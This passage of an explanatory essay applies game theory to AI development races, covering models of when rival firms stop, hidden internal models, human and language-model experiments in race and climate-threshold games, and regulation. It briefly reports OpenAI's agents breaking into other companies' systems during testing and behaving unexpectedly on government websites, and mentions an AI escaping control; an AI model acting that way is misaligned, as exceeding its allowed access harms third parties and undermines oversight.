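When monitoring is faster than the minimum, stopping first is better than racing forever, but stopping second is better still. Suppose that a firm's rival has just stopped. If the firm races on until it finds out and then stops, its future is worth

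V_W = (1 + ω/*r*)/(*r* + λ − α + ω).

This has the same numerator as V_S and a smaller denominator. During the lag, the second firm's technology improves while its rival's stands still, so the second firm's profit grows at rate α and the first firm's shrinks at rate β. Both firms face the same danger. With the example's numbers, the two positions compare as follows.

| Average lag | Value of stopping first | Value of stopping second | Advantage of going second |
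|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.68 | 6.88 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 8.90 | 9.53 | 0.63 |
| 0.01 | 9.88 | 9.95 | 0.07 |

The firms are therefore in something like the war of attrition described earlier, in which each party gives way at a rate equal to its loss per unit of time from delay divided by its loss from acting first. Here the loss from acting first is the other firm's advantage, which is roughly (α + β)/(*r*ω) when monitoring is fast. If news travels ten times faster, this advantage is about a tenth as large. But in this example each firm loses about 7.5 per unit of time while a joint stop is delayed, however fast news travels. So the rate at which firms give way rises in proportion to ω, and the average delay is proportional to 1/ω.

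Fudenberg and Koh prove a more general version of this result, with an upper bound on the expected delay in every equilibrium. In the example, the bound applies only when ω exceeds about 18. When ω is between 1/15 and about 18, both firms still stop eventually in every equilibrium unless disaster strikes first, but the theorem gives no bound on how long they wait.

### When a firm doubts that its rival would ever stop

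So far each firm has known that if it stopped and its rival found out, the rival would stop too. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm may be a "crazy" type that never stops. They measure trust by the odds that a firm is rational, *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that it is rational.

One way a rational firm can now stop is to stop first and hope that its rival is rational and finds out in time. Stopping first is worth V_S if the rival is rational and 0.74 if it is not, so the firm will do it only if the expected value is at least the 1.18 it would get from racing.

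Alternatively, both rational firms can stop at a moment that each expects. The temptation then is to keep racing and stop only on news that the other has really done so. If the rival is rational, this wait costs the firm the difference between a joint stop, worth 10, and V_W. If the rival is crazy, waiting saves the firm from stopping alone and so gains it 1.18 − 0.74, or about 0.44. A joint stop holds only if

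*p*(10 − V_W) ≥ (1 − *p*) × 0.44.

When a joint stop requires less trust than stopping first does, these two conditions divide trust into three zones:

- **Low trust.** Neither way of stopping is worthwhile. In every equilibrium both firms race until disaster strikes, even if both are rational.
- **Medium trust.** Rational firms will stop together if each expects the other to, but neither will go first. A joint stop and an endless race are both equilibria.
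- **High trust.** Stopping first is worthwhile against a rival that would otherwise race until it heard the news, so a certain endless race is no longer an equilibrium.

Faster news makes it easier to stop first, because the rival responds sooner. It also makes a joint stop harder to sustain, because a firm loses less by waiting for proof. The next table converts the required odds into probabilities and applies them to a firm that gives its rival about an 8.3% chance of being rational (odds of 0.09).

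| Average lag | Probability needed for a joint stop | Probability needed to stop first | Outcome at 8.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9% | 30% | Joint stop or endless race |
| 2 | 8.7% | 17% | Endless race |
| 1 | 12% | 11% | Endless race |
| 0.5 | 18% | 7.9% | Stopping first becomes worthwhile |

At these odds, the joint stop no longer works once ω passes about 0.43 (an average lag of 2.3), and stopping first becomes worthwhile only when ω reaches about 1.79 (an average lag of 0.56). Between those speeds, neither way of stopping works. If trust is low, a modest improvement in monitoring can therefore do harm by ruling out the joint stop without making it worthwhile to stop first.

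Even "high" trust can leave a considerable risk that two rational firms will race forever. Fudenberg and Koh derive an upper limit on this probability by dividing the odds needed to stop first by the actual odds and squaring the result. When the actual odds are 0.09 and news is instant, the limit is about 30%. With even odds and an average news lag of 0.1, it is 0.3%.

All these probabilities are far below the two thirds needed in the first stag hunt table, mainly because racing is so dangerous in this example. If the unit of time is a year, a hazard of 1 means a 63% chance of disaster in the first year. At that hazard, and with instant news, a firm should stop first if it thinks its rival is at least 4.7% likely to be rational. If the hazard is 0.6 and nothing else changes, this threshold rises to 13%. It approaches 19% as the hazard falls toward 0.5, below which a firm would keep racing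 even if its rival had stopped.

The probability required for a joint stop is more sensitive to the hazard. With an average lag of 4, it rises from 7% at a hazard of 1 to 34% at 0.6, and it approaches 100% as the hazard nears 0.5. Someone who thinks the yearly risk is closer to 10% could divide the hazard and both profit rates by ten. The required probability would then be 23% for stopping first with instant news and about 50% for a joint stop with an average lag of 4. The existence of the three zones is therefore better supported than any particular number in the table.

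A rival that never stops may also be rational. If it believes that the hazard is 0.4, continuing alone is its best choice in this example. A developer may therefore have little trust in a competitor simply because the two disagree about the danger, as Dario Amodei and Sam Altman appear to.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

A developer may also fear that a rival will promise to slow down and then race in secret. Fudenberg and Koh modelled this in September by adding hidden AI models to the setup in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where firms can change speed at any time. In the extended version, each new AI model stays inside the company for a fixed lag *L* before release. Until then, it is invisible to the rival and brings neither profit nor danger.

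Suppose both firms have been pacing at the speed of safety progress, *g*, and one secretly starts to race at speed 1. Its rival sees the first sign of this after a lag *L*, when the cheat already has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. The rival can then race too, but it can't close the gap while the cheat keeps racing. A longer lag therefore means a larger lead and a greater temptation to cheat.

Joint pacing fails at every lag if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff for pacing given earlier. If the effective hazard is at or above the upper cutoff, joint pacing can hold at any lag, because a firm would rather pace than race even if its rival never punished it for racing. If the effective hazard is between the two cutoffs, and the hazard itself always stays below the upper one, joint pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag, *L*, is no greater than a limit, *L**.

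The limit can be worked out for the profit and discount rates of the earlier example (α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 1/2) with a constant hazard of 0.9 above the safety threshold. Secret racing is then worth

0.417 − 0.072*e*^(−2.4*L*)

per unit of initial profit, against 0.4 for joint pacing. With no lag this comes to 0.345, the same as open racing. It reaches 0.4 when *L* is about 0.61, roughly half the average time a race would last before disaster. If the hazard is 0.6, the limit drops to 0.09, or about 5% of that time. Firms near the lower cutoff can therefore sustain pacing only if they reveal new models almost immediately.

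In this model, unlike in *Racing to Ruin*, a shorter lag never makes cooperation harder. The firms don't doubt each other's rationality, and earlier news exposes cheating sooner, which makes it less profitable. When the news is instead that a rival has stopped, a firm can gain by waiting. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that developers could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by having an outside evaluator work inside the company.

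The assumption that unreleased models are harmless is doubtful, since OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems during testing. If hidden models were dangerous from the start, a firm would have somewhat less reason to race in secret, because the danger would begin before the extra profit did. Secret racing would also put the rival at risk before the rival knew about it.

### What outsiders can see

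The time between a model's first internal use and its release has varied widely. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) put it at roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4. For GPT-5, they could establish only that outside testers had the model for three weeks, and OpenAI's own staff may have had it longer. Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally on 24 February 2026. It announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, and gave access only to a small group of cybersecurity partners.

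These gaps may grow. Delaney and colleagues suggest that companies may become reluctant to release models that greatly speed up AI research, because releasing them would help competitors. The forum post *Model access for third parties* argues that the lags before Mythos mattered little, since the internal models were only slightly better than the public ones, but that future models might be available internally several months before release. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm is tempted to cheat because of the lead it can build during the lag. The same six weeks would therefore matter more if AI greatly sped up research inside the company.

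Outsiders can learn that a company has paused work sooner than they learn about its models. OpenAI has paused part of its work twice. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described a slowdown on 10 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported the first pause on 18 August, when the two weeks were over but the largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models*, reported for the Associated Press on 26 September that OpenAI had decided on the second pause the day before, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites.

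If a unit of time in *Racing to Ruin* is a year, stopping first becomes worthwhile at a lag of about seven months when the odds are 0.09, and a lag of a day or even a few weeks is far below that. But the real situation is less favorable than this comparison suggests, because in the model news of a stop is conclusive and the stop is permanent, whereas OpenAI's rivals had to take its word for a temporary pause. A company that wants others to follow also has good reason to announce that it has stopped, but no such reason to announce that it has quietly started again.

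New laws require developers to report on their internal models, but mainly to governments. According to Delaney and colleagues, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require reports on the risks of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. Both laws also make developers publish their plans for managing these risks, but set no minimum standard for the plans. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice are expected to tell the EU's AI Office how they use their models, including to develop other models.

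In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note that neither the Californian law nor the European code specifies which facts about internal models developers should disclose or make public. They propose, among other things, that developers report benchmark scores and the share of internal computing work that goes to these models. They also warn that if a company revealed publicly that it had moved a lot of computing power to internal use, its competitors might speed up. To avoid this, they suggest that developers publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties. This would help a government judge the danger but would do little to shorten the lag between one developer and another, unless the third party could tell rivals whether a company was keeping to an agreed pace.

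METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has come closest to such a position. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to nonpublic information about how the companies used them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Fudenberg and Koh cite the risk report when discussing the gap between internal and public models. The report covers February and March 2026 and came out on 19 May, so its readers learned about the situation at least seven weeks late. All four companies are American, so none of them could learn from it how fast a Chinese competitor was moving.

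## How people and language models play these games

The firms in these models calculate their best replies exactly and know that their rivals do the same. Researchers have tested how people and language models behave in similar games, played for small payments or none. In some of these games, haste endangers only the player who wins a race, and players respond mainly to each other's last moves. In others, a whole group shares the danger, and its success depends heavily on how precisely its members know where the danger begins.

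### A race for a £2 prize

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired strangers online and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round, both players simultaneously chose either safe development, which moved them 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. Each then saw the other's choice, so there was no detection lag. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, for an expected length of nine rounds.

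The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned points each round: 1 each if both were safe, 2 each if both were unsafe, and otherwise 2.4 for the unsafe player and 0.6 for the safe one.

At the end of the race, the winner, or each player in a tie, could suffer a setback that wiped out everything that player had earned, but the loser could not. The probability of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. Fernández Domingos and Han used maximum risks of 10%, 60% and 90%.

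Suppose first that each player must choose one kind of development for the whole race. If *m* is the maximum risk, a player can expect these points:

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 59 | 5.4 |
| **Always unsafe** | 121.6(1 − *m*) | 68(1 − *m*) |

Safe play does at least as well as unsafe play against a safe rival when *m* is at least 0.515, and against an unsafe rival when *m* is at least 0.921. Below 0.515, the only equilibrium is for both players to be unsafe. Between 0.515 and 0.921, there are two equilibria, one where both are safe and one where both are unsafe. Above 0.921, both play safe. The game is a prisoner's dilemma from 0.13, the level given earlier at which joint safety starts to do better than joint unsafe play, to 0.515, and a stag hunt from 0.515 to 0.921.

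These equilibria change when players can react to each other. A player who is unsafe once and then copies a rival who is always safe wins by half a step. In a nine-round race, that player takes the whole prize with a setback risk of only 10%, even if the maximum risk is 90%. Always playing safe is therefore no longer an equilibrium at any of the three maximum risks. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the rival after a safe or an unsafe start. In equilibrium, both players are unsafe throughout at 10% and 60%, and both start safe and stay safe at 90%. In their simulation of how such strategies spread, 99% of choices are unsafe at 10% risk, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%, according to Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*.

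People's choices differed less sharply between versions of the game. Of 471 recruits, 340 finished the experiment. From the second round on, they chose unsafe development 64% of the time in the 10% version and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% versions. The preregistered comparison, between the 60% and 90% versions, showed no difference. The researchers added the 10% version later, and 69% of its players were South African, against 23% in the 60% version. Its higher rate of unsafe play is not statistically significant in a regression that accounts for players' backgrounds. Players' appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict unsafe play.

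The rival's last move mattered much more. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after an unsafe move by the rival as after a safe one.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but only when both players had just chosen safely. That result is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). Players who had just chosen unsafely were less likely to do so again the further behind they were. When these situations are combined, players who were ahead chose unsafely slightly more often, if anything, perhaps because unsafe choices had put them ahead. All the findings about position and the rival's moves come from analyses that the researchers devised after their registered predictions had failed.

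The finding that people speed up in response to a rival's haste is the better supported one, and it agrees with many experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It gives some support to models in which a firm holds back from speeding up because it expects its rival to respond. It also means that one hasty move can set off others. Pham and colleagues roughly sorted participants into groups, and half fell into one that tended to start with an unsafe choice and then follow the rival.

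### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues then had seven large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the race against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano acted unsafely 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%. People did so 56% of the time, close to GPT-5.4-nano's 54%. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

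Models with averages similar to people's could still play differently. The researchers found eleven common patterns of moves in the pooled records, and people used all eleven. For GPT-5-nano, 95% of records matched one of just three patterns, and almost all of the two Claude models' records matched one of two. GPT-5.4-nano's average was nearly human, but more than half of its records matched none of the eleven.

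The models also responded differently to risk. GPT-5-nano was unsafe in 12% to 15% of rounds whatever the maximum risk, while Gemini 3 Flash went from 100% at the lowest level to 54% at the highest. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in nearly every round at low risk and almost none at high risk. Its average of 33% matches a policy of being unsafe only at the lowest of the three levels. This is the best joint policy, because two safe players expect 59 points each, while two unsafe players expect 61 each at a maximum risk of 10% and 27 at 60%. But each copy played another copy with the same habits, which is easier than trusting a stranger.

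A line in the prompt describing how willing the company's executive was to take risks could outweigh all of this. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The human players' measured risk attitudes had almost no connection with their choices.

It is uncertain whether the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in detail only on a different and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated an expected payoff only 17% of the time. Six of the stories told around the game also changed its moves when the letter P stood for safe development and Q for unsafe, but none did when the letters were swapped. Stronger models may well do better on such tests, but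 a plausible sequence of moves is not enough to show that they would.

Only the two small OpenAI models were tested in races with three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model shows the steady rise that the theory of larger races might suggest. However, the payments and the length of the prompt also changed with the number of companies, and each combination of model, number of companies and risk had only ten races.

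Language models are therefore poor stand-ins for rival developers, even if their average choices match people's. Disagreement about danger is one of the main things that can keep a race going, and a simulation in which one model plays every company removes most of it. A designer can restore disagreement by giving the companies different personas, but then the result largely reflects those personas. Simulations that add regulators have the same weakness.

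### A danger the whole group shares

In the race, a player's unsafe choices never endangered the rival. In the collective-risk dilemma, which Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008 to study climate change, all players share the danger. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, all players keep what they have left. Otherwise, they all lose it with probability *p*.

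A player who gives a fair share of 20 to a successful group keeps 20. If nobody gives, each player expects to keep 40(1 − *p*), which is 36 when *p* is 10% and 4 when *p* is 90%. The group therefore does better by filling the pool when *p* is above one half. Even then, giving nothing remains an equilibrium because no player can fill the pool alone, so at high risk the game is a six-player stag hunt.

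*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports that Milinski's groups reached the target in half of their games when the risk of loss was 90%, and in none when it was 10%. The failures at 10% made sense because avoiding the risk cost more than it was worth. At 90%, half the groups lost most of what they could have kept.

Talking helps players cooperate. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) ran a version of the game in which players exchanged proposals and pledges before the first and sixth rounds. The pledges were not binding, and each player lost 90% of any remaining money if the group missed the target. Nine out of ten groups reached a known target of $120.

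Players are also tempted to let others contribute first. Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, simulated populations in which more successful strategies spread. Players who gave their fair share every round lost out to players who held back early and made up the difference later. This resembles the reward for stopping second in *Racing to Ruin*, except that the players who held back did eventually contribute.

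Huynh and colleagues had five language models play the game. Four contributed about the fair share at every risk above zero, and four of the five contributed even at zero risk, when the money was wasted. Several correctly identified which strategy paid better at a given risk but didn't change how they played. The models' cooperation looks more like a habit of sharing costs equally than a response to risk.

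Qwen3-235B usually paid its share for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, but when Qwen replaced one of them, only 11 of 30 groups did. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to pay slightly more than they had to, so they could absorb the same shortfall. An agreement can fail because of one small breach if it needs everything its members have promised.

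### When nobody knows where the danger begins

All these groups knew how much they had to pay. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when groups don't know, with 400 students in Magdeburg who played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged an individual amount, but neither was binding.

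When the threshold was known to be 150 chips, the obvious plan was for each of the ten students to buy 15. If the other nine do so, the last student's 15 chips decide whether the group reaches the threshold. That student spends €6 on them, gets back €0.75 and avoids losing €15, so free-riding would leave the student €9.75 worse off.

In another version, the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. Within that range, each additional chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each student. Together with the usual €0.05, a €1 chip returns €0.20 to its buyer and €2 to the group. The group should therefore buy all 200 chips, but no student gains by buying an expensive one. Without the expensive chips, the group can reach at most 100, where catastrophe is still certain. Cheap chips then return only €0.05 for €0.10, so students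 don't gain by buying those either. The only equilibrium is to buy nothing, which leaves each student with €16 instead of the €30 that full cooperation would bring.

Groups facing the uncertain threshold bought only 77 chips on average, while groups that knew the threshold bought 151. The groups facing uncertainty had pledged slightly more, about 158 chips in total, but 82% of the students bought less than they had pledged. Barrett and Dannenberg also varied the size of the loss, between €10 and €20, which made no significant difference. Across both kinds of loss, 18 of the 20 groups that knew the threshold avoided catastrophe, compared with none of the 20 that did not know it. In each of the two groups that failed despite knowing the threshold, one student had bought far less than promised.

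If the uncertainty about the threshold spans a range *w* chips wide, a €1 chip within that range returns €(15/*w* + 0.05) to its buyer, which is at least €1 only if *w* is below about 16. In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg tested ranges narrower and wider than this. Hurlstone and colleagues give the results, shown here beside the calculated returns.

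| Threshold | Return to the buyer of a €1 chip | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 for the decisive chip | 80% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0% |

Better information can also come too late or still be too vague. In three more versions of their ten-round game, Hurlstone and colleagues first told groups only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, they told some groups that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. Without a warning, 30% of groups contributed at least $120, the middle of every range, compared with 40% after the vague warning and 70% after the precise one. With ten groups in each version, even the increase to 70% could be chance, although the precise warning clearly raised contributions. Only 20% of the groups given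 the precise warning contributed the $132 ($22 a player) that would have made them safe.

AI developers are in a worse position than any of these groups because nobody knows even the probability that a particular level of capability is dangerous. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that cooperation suffered most when players knew neither the threshold nor the probabilities of where it lay. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, both firms know exactly where danger begins. The experiments suggest that much of the firms' restraint in that model may depend on this knowledge. They also suggest that research into where danger begins could increase cooperation more than research into how bad a catastrophe would be, provided everyone already agrees that it would be bad enough to avoid.

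AI risk may have no sharp threshold. Developers could still agree on a limit, such as a cap on computing power, but exceeding it would not by itself cause a catastrophe. They would lack the fear that made the students in Magdeburg cooperate, and some other penalty would have to replace it.

### From players to companies and states

The setback in the race experiment resembles a scandal or a lawsuit that ruins the company responsible and spares its competitors. A player could escape it by coming second, and when the maximum risk was 90%, staying half a step behind an unsafe rival was a sensible plan. But coming second offers no protection against an AI system that escapes everyone's control. The threshold games are a closer comparison for that kind of danger, though their players could not gain a lead over one another that lasted beyond the game.

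The experiments used small stakes. Participants in the race received £2 for taking part and at most £5 more, and Barrett and Dannenberg gave each student an extra €20 so that nobody would lose their own money. People may gamble more freely with such sums than a chief executive would with a company, so the 56% rate of unsafe play is weak evidence of how often developers will cut corners. The effect of threshold uncertainty is less open to this objection because it follows from the ratio between what a chip costs and what it returns to the buyer, which stays the same if all the amounts are scaled up equally.

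The players also had at most two minutes for each move in the race, and no board, investor or voter could punish them for falling behind. A chief executive who pauses may lose the confidence of investors, and a negotiator who accepts a stricter limit than other countries may lose an election. The experiments leave out these pressures to wait, but they also leave out much that helps real organisations cooperate, including expert staff, contracts, and years of dealing with the same people under their own names.

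Most of these players started equal, unlike developers and states. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an exception, an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which software made three of six players pay the maximum for three rounds while the other three paid nothing. When the players then chose for themselves, those who had kept their money still paid much less than the others. Groups that could exchange pledges succeeded far more often, because the richer players promised to make up the difference and the poorer ones believed them. A developer or country with a large lead might also make an agreement more likely by offering to take on more of the burden. But Tavoni's players knew exactly how much the group needed, and each could watch the others pay.

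## How developers and regulators wait for each other

The players in those experiments had nobody above them who could change the rules. Governments can change the rules for AI developers, but both governments and developers have mostly held back. Each side has its own reasons to delay, and the other side's delay gives it another reason.

### Why a regulator waits

David Collingridge described the regulator's problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a government could still change its course easily, but nobody knows enough about its harms to say what should change. By the time the harms are clear, businesses and customers have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse, so that mistakes do less damage, because he did not think better forecasting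 would solve this dilemma.

Economists give the regulator a more precise reason to wait, which they call option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more information arrives. Suppose a rule would cost society 40, and there is a 30% chance that AI is seriously dangerous. The rule would prevent 200 of harm if AI is dangerous and nothing otherwise, so acting now is worth 0.3 × 200 − 40 = 20, which is better than never acting. But suppose the government would learn within a year whether the danger is real, and that a dangerous technology would do 20 of its harm in that year. The government could then pass the rule only if AI proved dangerous, so waiting is worth 0.3 × (180 − 40) = 42, about twice as much as acting now.

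More generally, let *q* be the probability of danger, *K* the cost of the rule now, *K*′ its cost a year later and *h* the harm done in the meantime. Waiting saves *K* if there is no danger. If there is, it costs *h* plus any rise in the price of the rule. So waiting is better when

(1 − *q*)*K* > *q*(*h* + *K*′ − *K*).

In the example, the left side is 28 and the right side is 6. Acting at once would be the better choice only if entrenchment raised the cost of the rule from 40 to more than 113, or if more than 93 of the 200 in harm occurred in the first year. The government must also learn something during the year. If it would legislate at the end of the year even without a clear answer, waiting is better only if the chance of getting one is above about 21%.

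A politician who wants to wait until the danger is clearer is therefore assuming that the coming year will be informative and not too harmful. For AI, the first assumption is doubtful because what legislators learn goes out of date. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological advances had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative proposals in an earlier report by the House's AI task force (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). He offered this as a reason why Congress had not acted, but it is at least as good a reason to doubt that another year of study would help.

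Option value can also be a reason for governments to act. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out an early version of the argument in 1974, using the example of a wilderness that a developer wanted to build on. Destroying it would be irreversible, so uncertainty was a reason to delay building. For AI, the question is which mistake would be harder to reverse. A legislature can repeal an unnecessary rule, although some of the lost growth would not be recovered, while a catastrophe may be permanent. A rule that expires unless legislators renew it would limit the harm from regulating too early, in line with Collingridge's advice.

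Regulators also fear that companies will leave. In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman said in London that his company would stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI law then under negotiation. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. Trump has similarly suggested that local opposition would force data centers overseas (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The fear is better founded for data centers, which can go wherever land and power are cheap, than for sales. The EU's law applies to anyone who sells AI there, so a company that moved its offices would still have to comply unless it also gave up European customers. A limit on training is harder to enforce through access to customers, and rivalry between states matters more there.

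### Why a developer waits

A developer that wants less risk would still prefer a law to restraining itself, because a law also binds its rivals. A company can therefore sincerely ask for regulation while it keeps racing, as Bueno de Mesquita's point about common limits implied.

Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations cites investor pressure as another reason developers wait. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, he points out that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell the week their leaders called for slower progress. A law would hit every company's revenue at once, but a company that slowed down alone would have to explain to investors why its competitors had not.

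The prospect of a law also gives developers new reasons to wait. Money spent on one kind of precaution is wasted if the law later requires another. Early restraint can also count against a developer. Suppose a government caps each developer's computing power at 80% of what it used the year before. A developer that used 100 units could then use 80, but one that had already cut its use from 100 to 70 could use only 56. Developers that expect such a rule therefore have a reason to use as much as they can until it takes effect. A government can remove this incentive by announcing in advance that it will base each cap on computing use in an earlier year.

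A precaution that one company shows to be affordable may also become the legal minimum for all. That could discourage a company that uses its safety record to win customers, since it would no longer stand out. But a company that is losing business to less careful rivals because of the precaution would benefit, since those rivals would have to take it too. Anthropic argued along these lines when it endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025. It said the bill would require what several leading companies already did, and that without such a law, competition might lead them to cut back on safety and disclosure.

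### Restraint under the threat of a law

Companies sometimes restrain themselves to prevent legislation. Economists developed the theory of this for pollution. In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modelled a regulator and a firm that bargain over how much the firm will clean up, knowing that a law may follow if they fail to agree. The result can be better or worse for the environment than a law, depending on how likely the law is, which side has more bargaining power and what it costs the government to raise money. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett let the industry move first, and the public then decides whether to bear the cost of organising a political campaign.

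A small example in the spirit of the second model shows how the threat works. Let *x* be the industry's restraint, on a scale from 0 to 10. Each unit is worth 10 to the public, and restraint costs the industry *x*²/2. A law would require a level of 8. Campaigning for it costs the public 30, and the campaign succeeds with probability π. If the industry is already at level *x*, the campaign brings an expected gain of 10π(8 − *x*), which is no more than its cost once

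*x* ≥ 8 − 3/π.

An industry that dislikes the law will go exactly this far and no further.

| Chance that a campaign succeeds | Voluntary restraint | Its cost to the industry | Industry's expected cost if it does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 12.5 | 32 |
| 75% | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| 37.5% or less | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a bill's chance of passing halves from 100% to 50%, restraint falls by more than half, and it disappears well before the chance reaches zero. A strict bill that is unlikely to pass does not help much. A bill requiring the maximum of 10 with a 10% chance of passing brings no restraint, whereas a milder one requiring 6 with a 75% chance brings a restraint of 2.

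The public may still be better off accepting the industry's offer. At 75%, voluntary restraint is worth 40 to the public, while a campaign against an industry that had done nothing would be worth 0.75 × 80 − 30 = 30. The industry also gains, saving 16. Maxwell and his co-authors likewise found conditions under which both sides gain, counting the cost of political influence. They also found that American firms cut toxic emissions more where membership in conservation groups, their measure of the threat, had grown.

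When preventing a law takes effort from several companies, however, each can leave that effort to the others. Suppose two equal firms can prevent an otherwise certain law only if their levels of voluntary restraint average 5. Each would go as high as 8 before preferring the law, so one firm can stop at 2 and count on the other to go to 8. If both stop at 2, the law passes. Voluntary restraint is also easier to withdraw than a law. Once public attention has moved on, a company can relax its standards, and its critics must pay for a new campaign.

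The theory assumes that the industry dislikes the law. But if a developer wants a binding limit on everyone, its own good conduct may persuade legislators that no law is needed. In the example, voluntary restraint of 5 is just enough to end the campaign for a law that would have held its rivals to 8. Such a developer should say plainly that its own measures are no substitute for a rule, as Lehane did for OpenAI when he called for federal requirements. A legislator who would rather not act can still point to those measures.

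### Who has a reason to enforce

Passing a law does not end the waiting if nobody enforces it. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi et al., 2024) models this with evolutionary game theory, in which players copy the strategies that earn more. The model has separate populations of users, who adopt AI or refuse it, developers, who build it safely or cut corners, and regulators, who enforce the rules or let violations pass.

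*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the payoffs and gives them values. A developer earns 4 if users adopt its product. Developing safely costs it 0.5, and a regulator that enforces the rules fines it 1.5 for developing unsafely. A regulator also earns 4 from adoption, for instance through taxes on sales. Enforcement costs it *c*, and punishing a violator costs another 0.5 but brings a reward *b* from the government. If users always adopt the product, the payoffs are as follows, with the developer's first.

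| | Regulator enforces | Regulator is lenient |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | 3.5, 4 − *c* | 3.5, 4 |
| **Developer cuts corners** | 2.5, 3.5 − *c* + *b* | 4, 4 |

It is in a developer's interest to act safely if it expects regulators to enforce the rules more than a third of the time. But when all developers act safely, a regulator saves the cost of enforcement, *c*, by not enforcing, and developers then cut corners. Regulators have a reason to act against violators only if their reward for doing so, *b*, is greater than *c* + 0.5. The reward must be more than 1 when enforcement is cheap (*c* = 0.5) and more than 5.5 when it is expensive (*c* = 5). With a smaller reward, regulators never enforce and developers never act safely.

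Even a larger reward leaves some violations, because a regulator gains nothing from checking if there are none to find. In the mixed equilibrium, the share of developers who cut corners is *c*/(*b* − 0.5), where *c* is the cost of enforcement and *b* is the reward. The share is 20% if enforcement costs 0.5 and the reward is 3. If enforcement costs 5, the share is still 50% with a reward of 10.5.

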